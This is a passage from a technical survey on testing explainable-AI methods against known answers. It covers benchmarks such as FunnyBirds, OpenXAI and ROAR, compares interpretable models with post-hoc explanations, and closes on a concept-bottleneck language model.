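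The dataset has 39,761 of these simple questions and 100,000 complex ones, which may involve counting, comparing or locating objects. For the question "How many objects are to the left of the grey cube?", the relevant region could be the cube alone or the cube and everything to its left. Arras and colleagues accept that there is no uniquely correct region, so they store several masks for each complex question, from narrow to broad.

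They assume that a network that answers correctly has relied mainly on the object the question is about. Their network answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly, and they scored explanations only for its correct answers.

### One heatmap, two scores

Arras and colleagues measure how well a heatmap fits the mask in two ways. *Relevance mass accuracy* is the share of all relevance that lies inside the mask:

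mass accuracy = relevance inside the mask / total relevance

*Relevance rank accuracy* is the share of the heatmap's K brightest pixels that lie inside the mask, where K is the number of pixels in the mask.

Suppose a mask has 10 pixels and a heatmap distributes 100 units of relevance like this:

| Pixels | Number | Relevance of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the mask, bright | 4 | 12 | 48 |
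| Inside the mask, faint | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| Outside the mask | 8 | 5 | 40 |

The mask contains 48 + 12 = 60 of the 100 units, so the mass accuracy is 0.6. The ten brightest pixels are the four bright ones inside the mask and six of those outside it, so the rank accuracy is 4/10 = 0.4.

Mass accuracy penalises a heatmap less when the network needs only part of an object. A heatmap with all its relevance on one edge of the sphere still has a mass accuracy of 1. Clark and colleagues use the same measure because a network might recognise a T from two of its four blocks.

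These are the average scores of six of the ten methods on the simple questions:

| Method | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy | Share of relevance on any object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Plain gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
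| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.32 |

Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the network's output score back through the layers, dividing it at each step in proportion to each neuron's contribution. Guided backpropagation computes a version of the gradient, dropping negative signals on the way back. Integrated gradients placed almost all of its relevance on objects, but more than a quarter of it on the wrong objects.

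Grad-CAM computes a coarse map from a late layer and enlarges it to the size of the picture, so its relevance easily extends past the edges of a small object. On large objects, its mass accuracy rose to 0.29 and its rank accuracy to 0.55. Most of the brightest pixels were then in the right place, but low relevance values spread over the rest of the picture added up to most of the total.

The table overstates how well all the methods would perform in practice, because Arras and colleagues chose the settings that scored highest on these same questions. For integrated gradients, the best baseline was a uniform image in the average colour of the training pictures. With the usual black image as the baseline, the method's scores fell to 0.27 on both measures. A hospital that wants to explain its own network has no ground-truth masks for finding the better setting.

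The ranking also conflicts with the results of an earlier test, in which researchers scrambled a network's weights and checked whether the explanations changed. Grad-CAM passed and guided backpropagation failed. Arras and colleagues suspect that scrambled networks are too different from the one people want explained. But the results could both be right, because the scrambling test checks whether an explanation depends on the weights, while the ranking is based on whether it highlights the right part of the image.

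### Models whose own rule is the answer

A planted object is the right explanation only if the network uses it. Guidotti (2020), in *Evaluating local explanation methods on ground truth*, avoids having to assume that it does by generating the classifier itself, so the reason for every decision is known. Like Rudin, he objects that a surrogate can reproduce a black box's decision for a different reason.

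If a generated classifier refuses every applicant who has both a risk estimate below 70 and a recent inquiry, a correct explanation of a refusal names those two features and no others. According to *Generating data with available g.t. feature importance explanations*, from the software library teex, the library generates such a classifier and some artificial cases, and returns the cases with their labels and explanations. *Data Representing Ground-Truth Explanations to Evaluate XAI Methods* instead expresses explanations as equations, and tests LIME on three artificial datasets of this kind.

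Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022), in *OpenXAI*, kept the data real and made only the model simple. One of their datasets is the FICO credit data, on which they trained a logistic regression. Its weights serve as the correct explanation of every prediction. They then explained the model's predictions for 1,000 applicants and measured *feature agreement*, the share of the top features that an explanation has in common with the stored answer:

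| Method | Feature agreement |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients | 1.000 |
| LIME | 0.910 |
| Gradient times input | 0.205 |
| SHAP | 0.195 |
| Random scores | 0.149 |

SHAP's score seems hardly better than guessing, more because of the stored answer than because of any flaw in SHAP. The gradient of a logistic regression is proportional to its weights, so it has to score perfectly against an answer based on those weights. A Shapley value also depends on how far the applicant is from the average. Suppose an applicant is 0.1 above average on a feature with a weight of 2, and 3 above average on a feature with a weight of 1. The Shapley values for the log-odds are 0.2 and 3, so they rank the second feature first while the weights rank it second, although both rankings describe the model exactly.

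The perfect score of integrated gradients is odd for the same reason. The usual formula multiplies each slope by the feature's distance from the baseline, so its score should have been closer to that of gradient times input. Agarwal and colleagues probably used a version without this multiplication.

A bank that followed this ranking could choose badly, because one of the methods suggested in the commentary on the US credit rules gives the same reasons as SHAP for this kind of model, and those reasons would score badly here.

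### Removing one part at a time

In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) look for the correct explanation of a black-box network's output by changing the picture and measuring how the network responds. Their dataset has 50,500 computer-drawn pictures of 50 invented bird species, each with a different combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. The drawing program can redraw the same bird without its beak and leave the background intact.

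The importance of a part is the amount by which the network's score for the species falls when the part is missing:

importance of part j = f(picture) − f(picture without part j)

Suppose the score is 12 for the complete bird, 5 without the beak, 9 without the wings, 11 without the tail, and still 12 without the eyes or the feet. The importances are 7, 3, 1, 0 and 0, so a good explanation ranks the beak first and the wings second. The importances for the same picture can differ between networks, so the researchers measure them for each network instead of storing one answer with the dataset.

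A network trained only on complete birds might react to how strange a bird looks without a beak. Hesse and colleagues therefore randomly removed parts from half of the training pictures. If the remaining parts fitted several species, the network had to treat all of those species as possible.

They scored 24 combinations of a network and an explanation method. The overall score averages three others, which measure whether the explanation highlights the parts that matter and no others, whether it ranks them correctly, and whether it changes appropriately when the question is about a different species. The ranking score is (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is the rank correlation with the measured importances, so random rankings average 0.5.

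| Network | Explanation | Overall score | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet | Its own heatmap | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Vision transformer | A version of layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| VGG16 | Grad-CAM | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| ResNet-50 | Integrated gradients | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| ResNet-50 | Grad-CAM | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| ProtoPNet | Its own prototypes | 0.48 | 0.24 |

BagNet classifies small patches separately and combines the evidence, so its heatmap is close to its actual calculation. Grad-CAM, the worst method on the coloured objects, was among the best here for one network and mediocre for another. LIME got no ranking score because the version Hesse and colleagues used only marks regions as important or unimportant. The missing score counted as zero and lowered LIME's overall score to about 0.3, although it was good at finding the important parts.

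ProtoPNet's ranking score corresponds to a correlation of about −0.5, so it tended to rank the parts in the wrong order. Its patches were often badly placed, with 26.3% touching no part of the bird and 18.5% covering four or five parts. The patch and its prototype shared a part in only 510 of 1,000 matches.

These scores depend partly on how the researchers translated prototypes into importances. To get a part's importance, they added up the points of all the prototypes whose boxes covered it, but a person looking at the same boxes might read them differently. Hesse and colleagues advise caution when comparing different types of explanation.

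Removing parts one at a time can also miss important parts. Suppose a network can recognise a species from either its beak or its tail. Removing either one changes nothing, so both get an importance of 0, although the network would fail if both were missing. This can easily happen here, because there are only 50 species out of 2,592 possible combinations, and three parts are often enough to identify one. Another check in *FunnyBirds* accounts for this by listing every set of parts that is sufficient to identify the species and comparing the explanation with the set it matches best.

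### Silhouettes, outlines and tables

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) later extended this approach beyond colour pictures in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*. They turned the birds into black-and-white silhouettes, which left 47 species because some had differed only in colour. They then converted each outline into a time series by recording the distance from the centre to successive points along it. When they removed the wings from the picture, the corresponding stretch of the series changed.

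For tables, they used three features, each with values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. The label is "yes" if

0.5 × sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25 × sin(πx₂/2) + 0.125 × sin(πx₃/2) > 0.6

They trained a neural network on these labels. They measured a feature's importance as the change in the network's output when the feature was lowered by one step, because a feature can't be missing from a table the way a beak can be missing from a picture.

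The main score is *similarity*, the overlap between the explanation and the measured importances, where 1 is a perfect match:

| Method | Silhouettes | Time series | Table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.38 | – | 0.98 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.38 | – | 0.64 |
| SHAP | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| LIME | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| RISE | 0.34 | 0.52 | – |

(RISE hides random parts of the input and records how the output changes.)

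The test's design guarantees the plain gradient a near-perfect score on the table. For a step as small as 0.01, the change in the output is almost exactly 0.01 times the slope, and the gradient is the slope. As with the logistic regression, SHAP loses points because it measures something different. The measured importances are correct for a reader who wants to know what happens if a feature falls slightly, but not for one who wants to know why this prediction differs from the average, which is what SHAP explains.

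On the silhouettes, a second measure, which checks whether relevant pixels get higher scores than randomly chosen ones, nearly reversed the ranking. LIME came first with 0.93, and integrated gradients got 0.51, about the same as a random map. LIME divides the picture into regions before scoring them, which separates the bird from the background. It therefore gives the bird high scores, but often in the wrong part.

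SHAP may also have been at a disadvantage with the silhouettes because it had to estimate their scores from 25 altered copies of each picture, while LIME had 1,500. In the time series, it may have been hampered by treating up to 1,251 points as separate features, although neighbouring points on an outline depend on each other.

### Regions that people mark

Researchers can't remove a part from a real photograph or X-ray as cleanly as from a cartoon bird, so they usually ask people which region matters. *Saliency-Bench* (2023) brings together eight image datasets with such annotations and a standard procedure for scoring saliency maps. It also lists related collections, including chest X-rays on which radiologists outlined regions and texts in which people marked the reasons for a label.

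The stored answer is again a mask, but it marks what people consider relevant. Scoring an explanation method against it assumes that the network relies on the same things. Arras and colleagues point out that image classifiers often rely on an object's surroundings, and may fail to recognise a cow on a beach. If a network recognises cows by the grass around them, a faithful saliency map highlights the grass, but it gets a low score because the annotators outlined the cow.

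Conversely, a method that always points to the centre of the picture does well without examining the network, because photographers tend to put the subject in the middle.

Human annotations therefore measure plausibility. They can still be useful if someone has already shown that the explanation method is faithful. A low score then suggests that the network relies on the wrong part of the image, as the COVID-19 networks did with the markers at the edge of an X-ray. Without that evidence, either the network or the method could be the cause of a low score.

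### When the network takes another route

Datasets with planted features have the same problem. Agarwal and colleagues describe a dataset in which the label depends on features A and B, while C and D are correlated with them. A network can learn to use C and D instead and still be very accurate. An explanation that lists C and D is faithful to that network but counts as wrong because the stored answer is A and B.

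Something like this probably happened in the tetromino images. The linear model classified 89.7% of the images with white noise correctly at an α of 0.03. With smoothed noise, it reached 100% at an α of 0.02, although the shapes were fainter. The model probably cancelled the noise using neighbouring pixels, some of which lie outside the shape. A faithful explanation would highlight those outside pixels and lose points. Clark and colleagues intend this, because they want explanations to show which features are related to the class. Their scores for white noise are the better guide to faithfulness, because the background in those images contains nothing useful.

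In the scenes with coloured objects, a network could identify an object's shape from its shadow, but the masks leave shadows out. Arras and colleagues checked whether this affected the results by scoring colour questions separately, because an object's colour is visible only on the object itself. The scores hardly changed, with the best method reaching a mass accuracy of 0.87 on colour questions and 0.85 on all simple questions. Shadows therefore can't explain much of the difference between the methods.

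Other constructions protect against a different route more directly, but at some cost in realism:

| Construction | Protection against another route | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Generated classifier | The stored rule is the model, so there is no other route | There is no trained network, so methods that need its internal calculations can't take part |
| Weights of a logistic regression | The answer comes from the trained model | The model is simple enough to read without an explanation |
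| Removing parts | The researchers measure the answer on the trained network | It needs objects with removable parts, or tables with a few artificial features |
| Independent features | Features outside the stored answer can't stand in for those inside it | Real features almost always overlap |

The last row is Agarwal and colleagues' own solution. Their generator produces cases in well-separated clusters, and the features within each cluster are independent of each other. For each cluster, it randomly chooses which features affect the label and stores that choice as the answer for every case in the cluster. Agarwal and colleagues give a theorem that any accurate model trained on such data will follow the stored answer.

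The guarantee makes sense for small changes within a cluster, but a network must also identify which cluster a case belongs to before it can apply the right weights. Any feature whose average differs between clusters can help identify the cluster, including features that the stored answer marks as irrelevant. A method such as SHAP, which compares a case with the whole dataset, could correctly give these features some credit and still score lower for it. Because the features are independent within a cluster, they also share no noise that a network could cancel out, so the generator can't test how a method treats suppressor variables like those Clark and colleagues deliberately put into their images.

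## Why the two approaches have no shared test

Researchers could use a dataset with known explanations to compare an interpretable model with an explained black box, but they have rarely done so. Miró-Nicolau, Moyà-Alcover and Arias-Duart (2026), in *Exploring SAIG Methods for an Objective Evaluation of XAI*, reviewed 16 image benchmarks that come with known explanations. The benchmarks covered 32 explanation methods, four of them interpretable by design. They tested the interpretable methods five times in total and the post-hoc methods 121 times.

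All five uses of interpretable methods come from two benchmarks. FunnyBirds, the dataset of cartoon birds with removable parts, tested all four methods. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (Fresz, Loercher and Huber, 2024) tested one of them again. The other 14 benchmarks don't compare the two approaches.

Results from different benchmarks are also hard to combine. Eleven of the 16 have their own fixed images, so a hospital can't use them to test explanations of its own X-rays. The other five put several real pictures side by side in one larger picture, which works with any labelled image collection. Different explanation methods came first on different benchmarks, although some never came first on any. The reviewers suspect that the winner depends on the model and the data. They add that most of the benchmarks' creators had not examined earlier benchmarks, so few people noticed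 that the results conflicted.

### Is it superfluous to test an interpretable model?

The reviewers expected interpretable methods to be rare in these benchmarks because they consider such methods "transparent by definition", which would make an automatic test of their explanations "superfluous". Billa and colleagues similarly write that the design of an interpretable model guarantees an exact explanation. This is right for the FICO scorecard, because the card is the calculation and there is no separate explanation to check against it.

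The four interpretable methods in the benchmarks, BagNet, ProtoPNet, B-cos and X-DNN, are all neural networks. B-cos networks push their weights to line up with the input, so the calculation itself yields a heatmap. X-DNN drops the constant terms from an ordinary network, which makes integrated gradients quick to compute exactly. People can read only part of the calculation in each of the four. An explanation can be part of the calculation and still mislead people, as when concept bottlenecks leak information or prototypes match unrelated patches.

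The same problem can occur with tabular data. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) presents TICL³, a model that uses a tabular foundation model to find past cases similar to the new one, then fits a linear formula that makes the prediction. The formula's terms add up exactly to the model's score, but they don't show how the features influenced the choice of similar cases. A feature with a weight of zero can therefore still change the prediction. In a faster version, every weight was zero for 73.3% of the test cases in generated data, although the predictions still varied. Eisenberg and colleagues don't recommend that version for explanations, but it would count as interpretable by design in a survey.

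The reviewers also expected every post-hoc method to be less faithful than an interpretable one and to score worse, but found this was not true in Fresz and colleagues' benchmark, where the interpretable method was a B-cos network. The benchmark uses mosaics of four photographs, two from the target class and two from other classes. Its main measure is the share of positive importance that falls on the target photographs.

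Miró-Nicolau and colleagues suspect that the B-cos result arose because the mosaic test needs an accurate network. If a network mistakes something in another photograph for the target class, a faithful heatmap highlights that photograph and loses points. This plausibly explains the B-cos result, but the FunnyBirds results also contradict the expectation. Although BagNet had the highest overall score there, ProtoPNet scored lower than every post-hoc method except LIME, which received zeros for tests that couldn't be applied to it. Interpretable networks are therefore worth testing.

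### Rules, curves and heatmaps

A shared test needs a way to compare explanations in different formats. The catalogue of evaluation methods from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, lists different measures for each format. Researchers compare heatmaps with marked regions, check concept explanations against labels for the concepts present, and score written explanations by how closely their wording resembles a reference text. Scores on these measures are not directly comparable.

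Converting every explanation to feature scores loses information. The first rule of the CORELS list predicts rearrest for anyone who is male *and* aged 18 to 20. For a 19-year-old man, Shapley values measured against someone who meets neither condition would give half the credit to sex and half to age. The split would be the same if the rule were male *or* aged 18 to 20, even though that rule would predict rearrest for every 40-year-old man. Reading the rule shows which case applies, but a test that accepts only feature scores would not measure this advantage.

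A test that requires the risk at other values of a feature would instead put Shapley values at a disadvantage, because they don't provide that information.

Even among heatmap methods, some give no negative scores for evidence against a class. Six of the seven measures that Fresz and colleagues define for their mosaics require such scores. Only B-cos, integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and SHAP provided them, so the other methods could be compared on only one measure.

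### Two models need two answers

An interpretable model and an explained black box are also two different models, and a correct explanation of one may be wrong for the other. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) trained ten models to identify people who had had a heart attack, using survey answers from 442,067 people in the United States. After they removed two features that reflect an existing diagnosis, an explainable boosting machine had an AUC of 0.843 and the foundation model TabICL had 0.844. But the explainable boosting machine's predictions had a correlation of only 0.83 with those of the foundation models, compared with about 0.99 with those of the tree-based models. Two models can therefore be equally accurate overall and still make different predictions for the same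 person, so a single column of correct explanations can't be faithful to both.

One solution is to explain the same model in two ways. Bin Tareaf and colleagues used the explainable boosting machine's exact importances as the correct answer and measured how closely SHAP and LIME matched them. This is a useful test of SHAP and LIME, but the interpretable model gets a perfect score by definition, and the post-hoc methods explain a model that people can already read.

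Another solution is to take the correct answer from the data. Eisenberg and colleagues used four generated tasks in which they knew which features determined each case's label. They told each method how many features to name, then scored its choice with F1. These are the averages over the four tasks:

| Model and explanation | F1 for finding the features | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| TICL³, its own weights | 0.54 | 0.71 |
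| MAPLE (another model with local linear formulas), its own weights | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| Explainable boosting machine, its own terms | 0.46 | 0.67 |
| Logistic regression, its own terms | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| Foundation model with LIME | 0.71 | 0.69* |
| Foundation model with integrated gradients | 0.65 | 0.70* |
| Foundation model with GradientSHAP | 0.60 | 0.69* |
| Foundation model with KernelSHAP | 0.60 | 0.69* |

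(*Measured after replacing the features that the explanation left out with their averages.)

All four post-hoc methods found more of the right features than any interpretable model did. Eisenberg and colleagues include the post-hoc methods only "for reference", because their scores don't determine any prediction. That is a good reason to doubt that the scores are faithful to the model, which the F1 column doesn't measure. The explainable boosting machine's terms describe the model perfectly but have an F1 score of 0.46, because the model itself relied on other features. In three of the tasks, the relevant features change from case to case, which is hard to represent with a sum of fixed curves.

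The post-hoc methods may have done well because the foundation model had learned the tasks better, rather than because the methods explained the model better. The accuracy column can't show which, since it reports the foundation model's accuracy only on altered data. A fair comparison would have to report the accuracy of all the models on the same unaltered cases.

The choice of standard therefore matters more here than the choice of method. The same explanation of the explainable boosting machine scores 0.46 when judged against the data and 1 when judged against the model. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), a study of satellite and aerial images, concludes that without an absolute correct answer there is "no direct notion of explanation error".

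### Accuracy benchmarks record no explanations

Datasets include the correct answers for predictions in a label column, so accuracy benchmarks have grown much faster than explanation benchmarks. TabArena ranks 99 entries by prediction error on 51 datasets, but those datasets contain no correct explanations to compare against. Even researchers who care about both qualities test accuracy far more widely. Eisenberg and colleagues measured accuracy in 386 combinations of a benchmark and a dataset, but evaluated explanations on only the four generated tasks and ten real datasets.

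Testing accuracy and explanation quality separately can make a bad model look good. When Eisenberg and colleagues removed the local part of TICL³ and left one linear formula for everyone, its accuracy on the ten datasets fell from 89.9% to 76.1%. But its explanations improved on two measures. One, how steadily the predicted probability falls as features are removed, rose from 0.53 to 0.61. A leaderboard based on that measure alone would rank the linear formula above the full model, even though the formula makes more than twice as many mistakes.

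### Removing features

Most researchers have to evaluate explanations without known answers. A recent systematic review counted more than 400 measures for doing so, according to the study of bird silhouettes by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues. A common approach is to remove the features that an explanation ranks highest and see how much the model's output or accuracy drops.

Both approaches can supply a ranking of the features, which is all the test needs, but the test makes the model process inputs unlike anything in its training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their network correctly classified 76.68% of the photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a constant value, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. The same kind of network, trained from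 scratch on photographs damaged in this way, reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to classify the photographs had therefore survived, so the first network must have failed mainly because the damage was unfamiliar.

A steep drop is therefore weak evidence that an explanation found the important pixels. In tabular data, removing one feature at a time can produce impossible applicants, such as one with more satisfactory accounts than total accounts. A reader can work out from a scorecard how it would score such an applicant. An ensemble was not trained on applicants like this, so its output for them may have little to do with how it treats real ones.

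Eisenberg and colleagues used a removal test to compare the two kinds of explanation on a single model. They explained TICL³ with its own weights and with nine post-hoc methods, then replaced features with their averages in the order given by each explanation. REAL-X, a post-hoc method that trains a network to select features, came first with 0.534, followed by TICL³'s own weights with 0.470. SHAP scored 0.384.

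It would be odd if REAL-X really described the formula better than the formula's own weights do. REAL-X may have detected how features affect the choice of similar cases, an effect the weights leave out. But the measure only checks whether the probability falls steadily, not how far it falls. REAL-X also did worst on another test, which used the selected features to reproduce the model's decisions. The removal test can't show which explanation is right.

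### Removing features and retraining

Hooker and colleagues proposed to avoid unfamiliar inputs by training a new network after each removal, a test called ROAR (RemOve And Retrain):

1. Use the explanation method to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels, for example the top 30%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
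4. Compare its accuracy on the altered test images with the accuracy after removing random pixels.

They applied this to 18 methods on three image collections, training five networks for each setting, more than 1,000 in total. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than random removal. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine the maps of many noisy copies of an image, did far better. But ordinary SmoothGrad, which also combines such maps, was worse than a single map.

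Although retraining solves one problem, it tests a new model rather than the one people wanted explained. Suppose a model outputs x1 and ignores x2, an exact copy of x1. A correct explanation names x1. If researchers remove x1 and retrain, the new model uses x2 and is just as accurate, so the correct explanation appears to have named an unimportant feature. Hooker and colleagues accept that accuracy may not fall until every redundant feature is gone, so they test several levels of removal.

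This is a serious problem for short interpretable models. The FICO scorecard uses three of the 23 features. If researchers removed those three and reran the algorithm, it would pick others and might lose little accuracy, even though the original card depended entirely on those three. For models that select features, Hooker and colleagues recommend first removing all the inputs that the model ignores, so that the retrained model can't switch to them. But the results for a short scorecard and an ensemble are then no longer comparable, because the two retrained models start with different information.

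Hooker and colleagues defend retraining with a generated example, but the example can also support the opposite conclusion. Only the first four of its 16 features contain information about the label. The researchers ranked the 12 uninformative features first, as the worst possible explanation. Without retraining, a linear model's accuracy fell quickly as these features were removed, which made the bad ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy stayed the same until all 12 were gone.

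In this example, though, all 16 features contain the same random noise. A least-squares model can use the 12 uninformative features to estimate this noise and subtract it from the other four. Features used this way are called suppressor variables. The original model's accuracy fell because it could no longer cancel the noise, so the test without retraining correctly showed that the model depended on these 12 features. The test with retraining was also correct in showing that they reveal nothing about the label by themselves.

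With photographs, the shape of the removed area can also reveal what was there. If an explanation outlines a bird precisely, removing those pixels leaves a grey patch in the shape of a bird, and a retrained network can learn to recognise the patch. Accuracy then stays high, and the precise explanation gets a poor score. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent "blurriness bias" in scores from ROAR and a related test, ROAD.

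### Scrambling the model

Another substitute is to scramble a network's weights, as in the test that Grad-CAM passed and guided backpropagation failed. A related test trains the network on shuffled labels. If a heatmap looks the same after either change, it can't depend on what the network has learned.

Fresz and colleagues point out that passing such a check is not enough to justify trust in a method, although failing it reveals a problem. A method that turned the weights into a meaningless pattern, different for every network, would pass.

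Testing whether an explanation changes when the model's parameters are randomized is almost useless for comparing the two approaches. A scorecard is its own explanation, so scrambling its points changes the explanation automatically. ProtoPNet would probably pass too, because random weights would change its similarity scores. But people would still misjudge what its matched image patches have in common, which is the failure that matters to them.

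### FunnyBirds compares both approaches

FunnyBirds comes closest to a shared test because Hesse and colleagues translated all the explanations into the same two forms: a list of the parts that matter and, where possible, a score for each part. Heatmaps and prototypes can then take many of the same tests. B-cos, X-DNN and ProtoPNet are variants of an ordinary network called ResNet-50 or use it as a component, which allows a comparison with post-hoc explanations of ResNet-50 itself:

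| System | Classification accuracy | Finds the parts that matter and no others | Overall explanation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| B-cos | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| X-DNN | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| ProtoPNet | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.48 |
| ResNet-50 with integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| ResNet-50 with Grad-CAM | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 with RISE | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
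| ResNet-50 with LIME | 1.00 | 0.86 | – |

Neither approach is better overall. BagNet scores clearly highest, but B-cos, X-DNN and integrated gradients are too close to rank. When Hesse and colleagues retrained some of the networks, the overall score changed by up to 0.039, more than the differences between these three. ProtoPNet usually highlighted the parts that mattered, but also many that didn't.

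The network makes a large difference even when the explanation method stays the same. Grad-CAM's overall score ranged from 0.66 on a vision transformer to 0.86 on VGG16, a range more than twice the gap between BagNet and ResNet-50 with integrated gradients. BagNet's high score may therefore mean that BagNet is easy to explain, not that its heatmap is an especially good kind of explanation. This distinction matters a great deal to a researcher comparing explanation methods, but hardly at all to a hospital choosing a complete system, because interpretable networks are meant to be easy to explain.

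FunnyBirds also reports accuracy, which most explanation benchmarks neglect. But all the systems classified at least 94% of the birds correctly, and several got nearly every one right. The task is too easy to show how much accuracy people would give up for a readable network on difficult images. The benchmark also includes no rule lists, additive models or concept bottlenecks.

### EXACT accepts only post-hoc methods

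A public leaderboard would let researchers test new methods on the same data without repeating each other's experiments. *EXACT* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes a prototype. Researchers submit the code of an explanation method, and the platform runs it, scores the explanations and adds the method to a ranking. Clark and colleagues had tested the prototype on their tetromino images and planned to add brain scans with artificial lesions and a small linear dataset with a known suppressor, and later text and tables.

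The platform can't currently test interpretable models, because it supplies a trained model and test data to each method, which must return one importance score per pixel. ProtoPNet would have to use its own network instead of the supplied one, and a rule list doesn't produce pixel scores. To include both approaches, the platform would have to accept complete systems and test their predictions as well as their explanations.

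Its three measures also show how much a ranking can depend on scoring. Two of them count only importance that falls exactly on the correct pixels. The third, based on the earth mover's distance, measures how far the importance would have to move to match the correct answer, divides this by the largest possible distance in the image, and subtracts the result from 1. Suppose a heatmap shows a perfect T 30 pixels to the left of the real one, and the two shapes don't overlap. The first two measures give 0. In a 64 by 64 pixel image, the largest distance is about 89 pixels, so the third gives 1 − 30/89 = 0.66.

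A more recent benchmark also tests only attribution methods. In *BEAM*, a paper for an August 2026 conference, Brandt, Strisciuglio and colleagues (2027) built image classifiers by hand so that they would know each pixel's exact contribution without having to guess what the network had learned. They found that attribution methods often highlighted every copy of an object even when only some copies affected the output.

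### A shared test, worked through

One possible test is to use each explanation to predict how a change to the input will affect the output of the model it describes, then run that model to check the prediction. This avoids having to compare rules with heatmaps. The following version for loan applications is an illustration, not an established benchmark.

1. The organiser chooses a list of changes to real applications, and keeps a change only if the result resembles other real applications. The models then don't have to deal with impossible applicants.
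2. Each competitor submits a model, a one-page explanation for each applicant, and a fixed rule for using that page to predict how a change affects the output.
3. The organiser applies the rule without access to the model, then runs the model on the changed application.
4. The organiser compares the predicted changes with the real ones, and separately measures how accurately the model predicts default for borrowers kept out of training.

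The explanation's score could be

relative error = average of |predicted change − real change| / average of |real change|

A score of 0 is perfect, and a score of 1 is no better than always predicting no change. Dividing by the size of the real changes prevents a model from getting a good score just because its output rarely changes.

Take the applicant from the FICO example, who has a risk estimate of 68 and an inquiry three weeks ago. The organiser tries an estimate of 75, an inquiry a year ago instead of three weeks ago, and both changes together. Each cell shows the predicted change in default risk and then the real one, in percentage points:

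| System | Estimate of 75 | Older inquiry | Both | Relative error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scorecard | −25.5 / −25.5 | −16.2 / −16.2 | −43.4 / −43.4 | 0 | 0.77 |
| Additive model, page shows curves only | −11.6 / −13.4 | −7.9 / −7.9 | −21.1 / −23.1 | 0.09 | 0.79 |
| Ensemble with Shapley values | −25 / −18 | −6 / −9 | −31 / −22 | 0.39 | 0.80 |

(The scorecard's changes follow from its points and risk table. The other systems and all the AUCs are invented.)

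The additive model makes small errors because its pair function for the risk estimate and card use didn't fit on the page. For the ensemble, the rule assumes that 75 and one year are the averages, and that moving a feature to its average removes its Shapley share. The risk estimate's share is 25 points, so the rule predicts a drop of 25, but the ensemble's output falls by only 18. Reporting the two scores separately lets the bank decide whether 0.03 of AUC is worth the less reliable explanation.

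Without the page limit, the ensemble's developer could get a perfect score by submitting all of the trees as the explanation, with an instruction to run them. Even with the limit, a page that a program can use may confuse people, as the decision trees in Bell and colleagues' study did. Loan officers could therefore make the predictions in a second round, all with the same amount of time.

The organiser would also need a rule for scoring explanations that don't cover every change. A counterfactual such as "an estimate of 73 would have led to approval" gives no prediction for an older inquiry. Treating the missing prediction as "no change" would penalise the counterfactual for changes it doesn't cover, while ignoring it would let competitors explain only the easy cases. Reporting the share of changes covered next to the error would at least show how much coverage differs.

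Even then, the test would favour explanations that help people anticipate changes in the model's output. Perfectly computed Shapley values can do badly on it, because they divide a prediction among the inputs and don't forecast how it would change. A low error also wouldn't show that a higher risk estimate makes anyone more likely to repay, because the test only checks the model's response.

Images would be harder to include, because parts of real photographs and X-rays can't be removed cleanly. If researchers submitted a rule for how a concept bottleneck model's diagnosis changes when its "bone spurs" score falls, the test could confirm the rule without checking whether that score measures bone spurs.

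## Built-in and post-hoc explanation in language models

Scorecards work for loans because every column of the data has a fixed meaning. One column of the FICO records always holds the number of satisfactory accounts, so a rule or a curve can refer to it. The seventh word of a text can be anything, and its effect depends on its neighbours, as "bad" does after "not". A language model also has far more possible outputs than yes or no. It builds text from *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and chooses each one from about 100,000, which is more than any readable rule list could cover.

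Developers who want an interpretable language model keep the large neural network and restrict part of it. Some force its last step to pass through named concepts. Others remove most of its connections so people can trace the rest. The alternative is to train an ordinary model and examine it afterwards.

### Steerling-8B and its concept layer

Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, applies the concept bottleneck to general text. The company Guide Labs released it in February 2026, and *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) later described how it works. Guide Labs builds inherently interpretable models, so its staff have an interest in the results. Its chief executive, Julius Adebayo, supervised the paper and argues in *Interpretable Intelligence* (2024) that reverse engineering has failed to produce systems people can reliably steer.

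A concept bottleneck needs labelled training data, and nobody could label more than a trillion tokens by hand. Madsen and colleagues had an existing language model attach short tags to 44 million passages. They grouped the tags into about 33,000 concepts, covering tone as well as subject matter, and trained a smaller model to label the remaining text.

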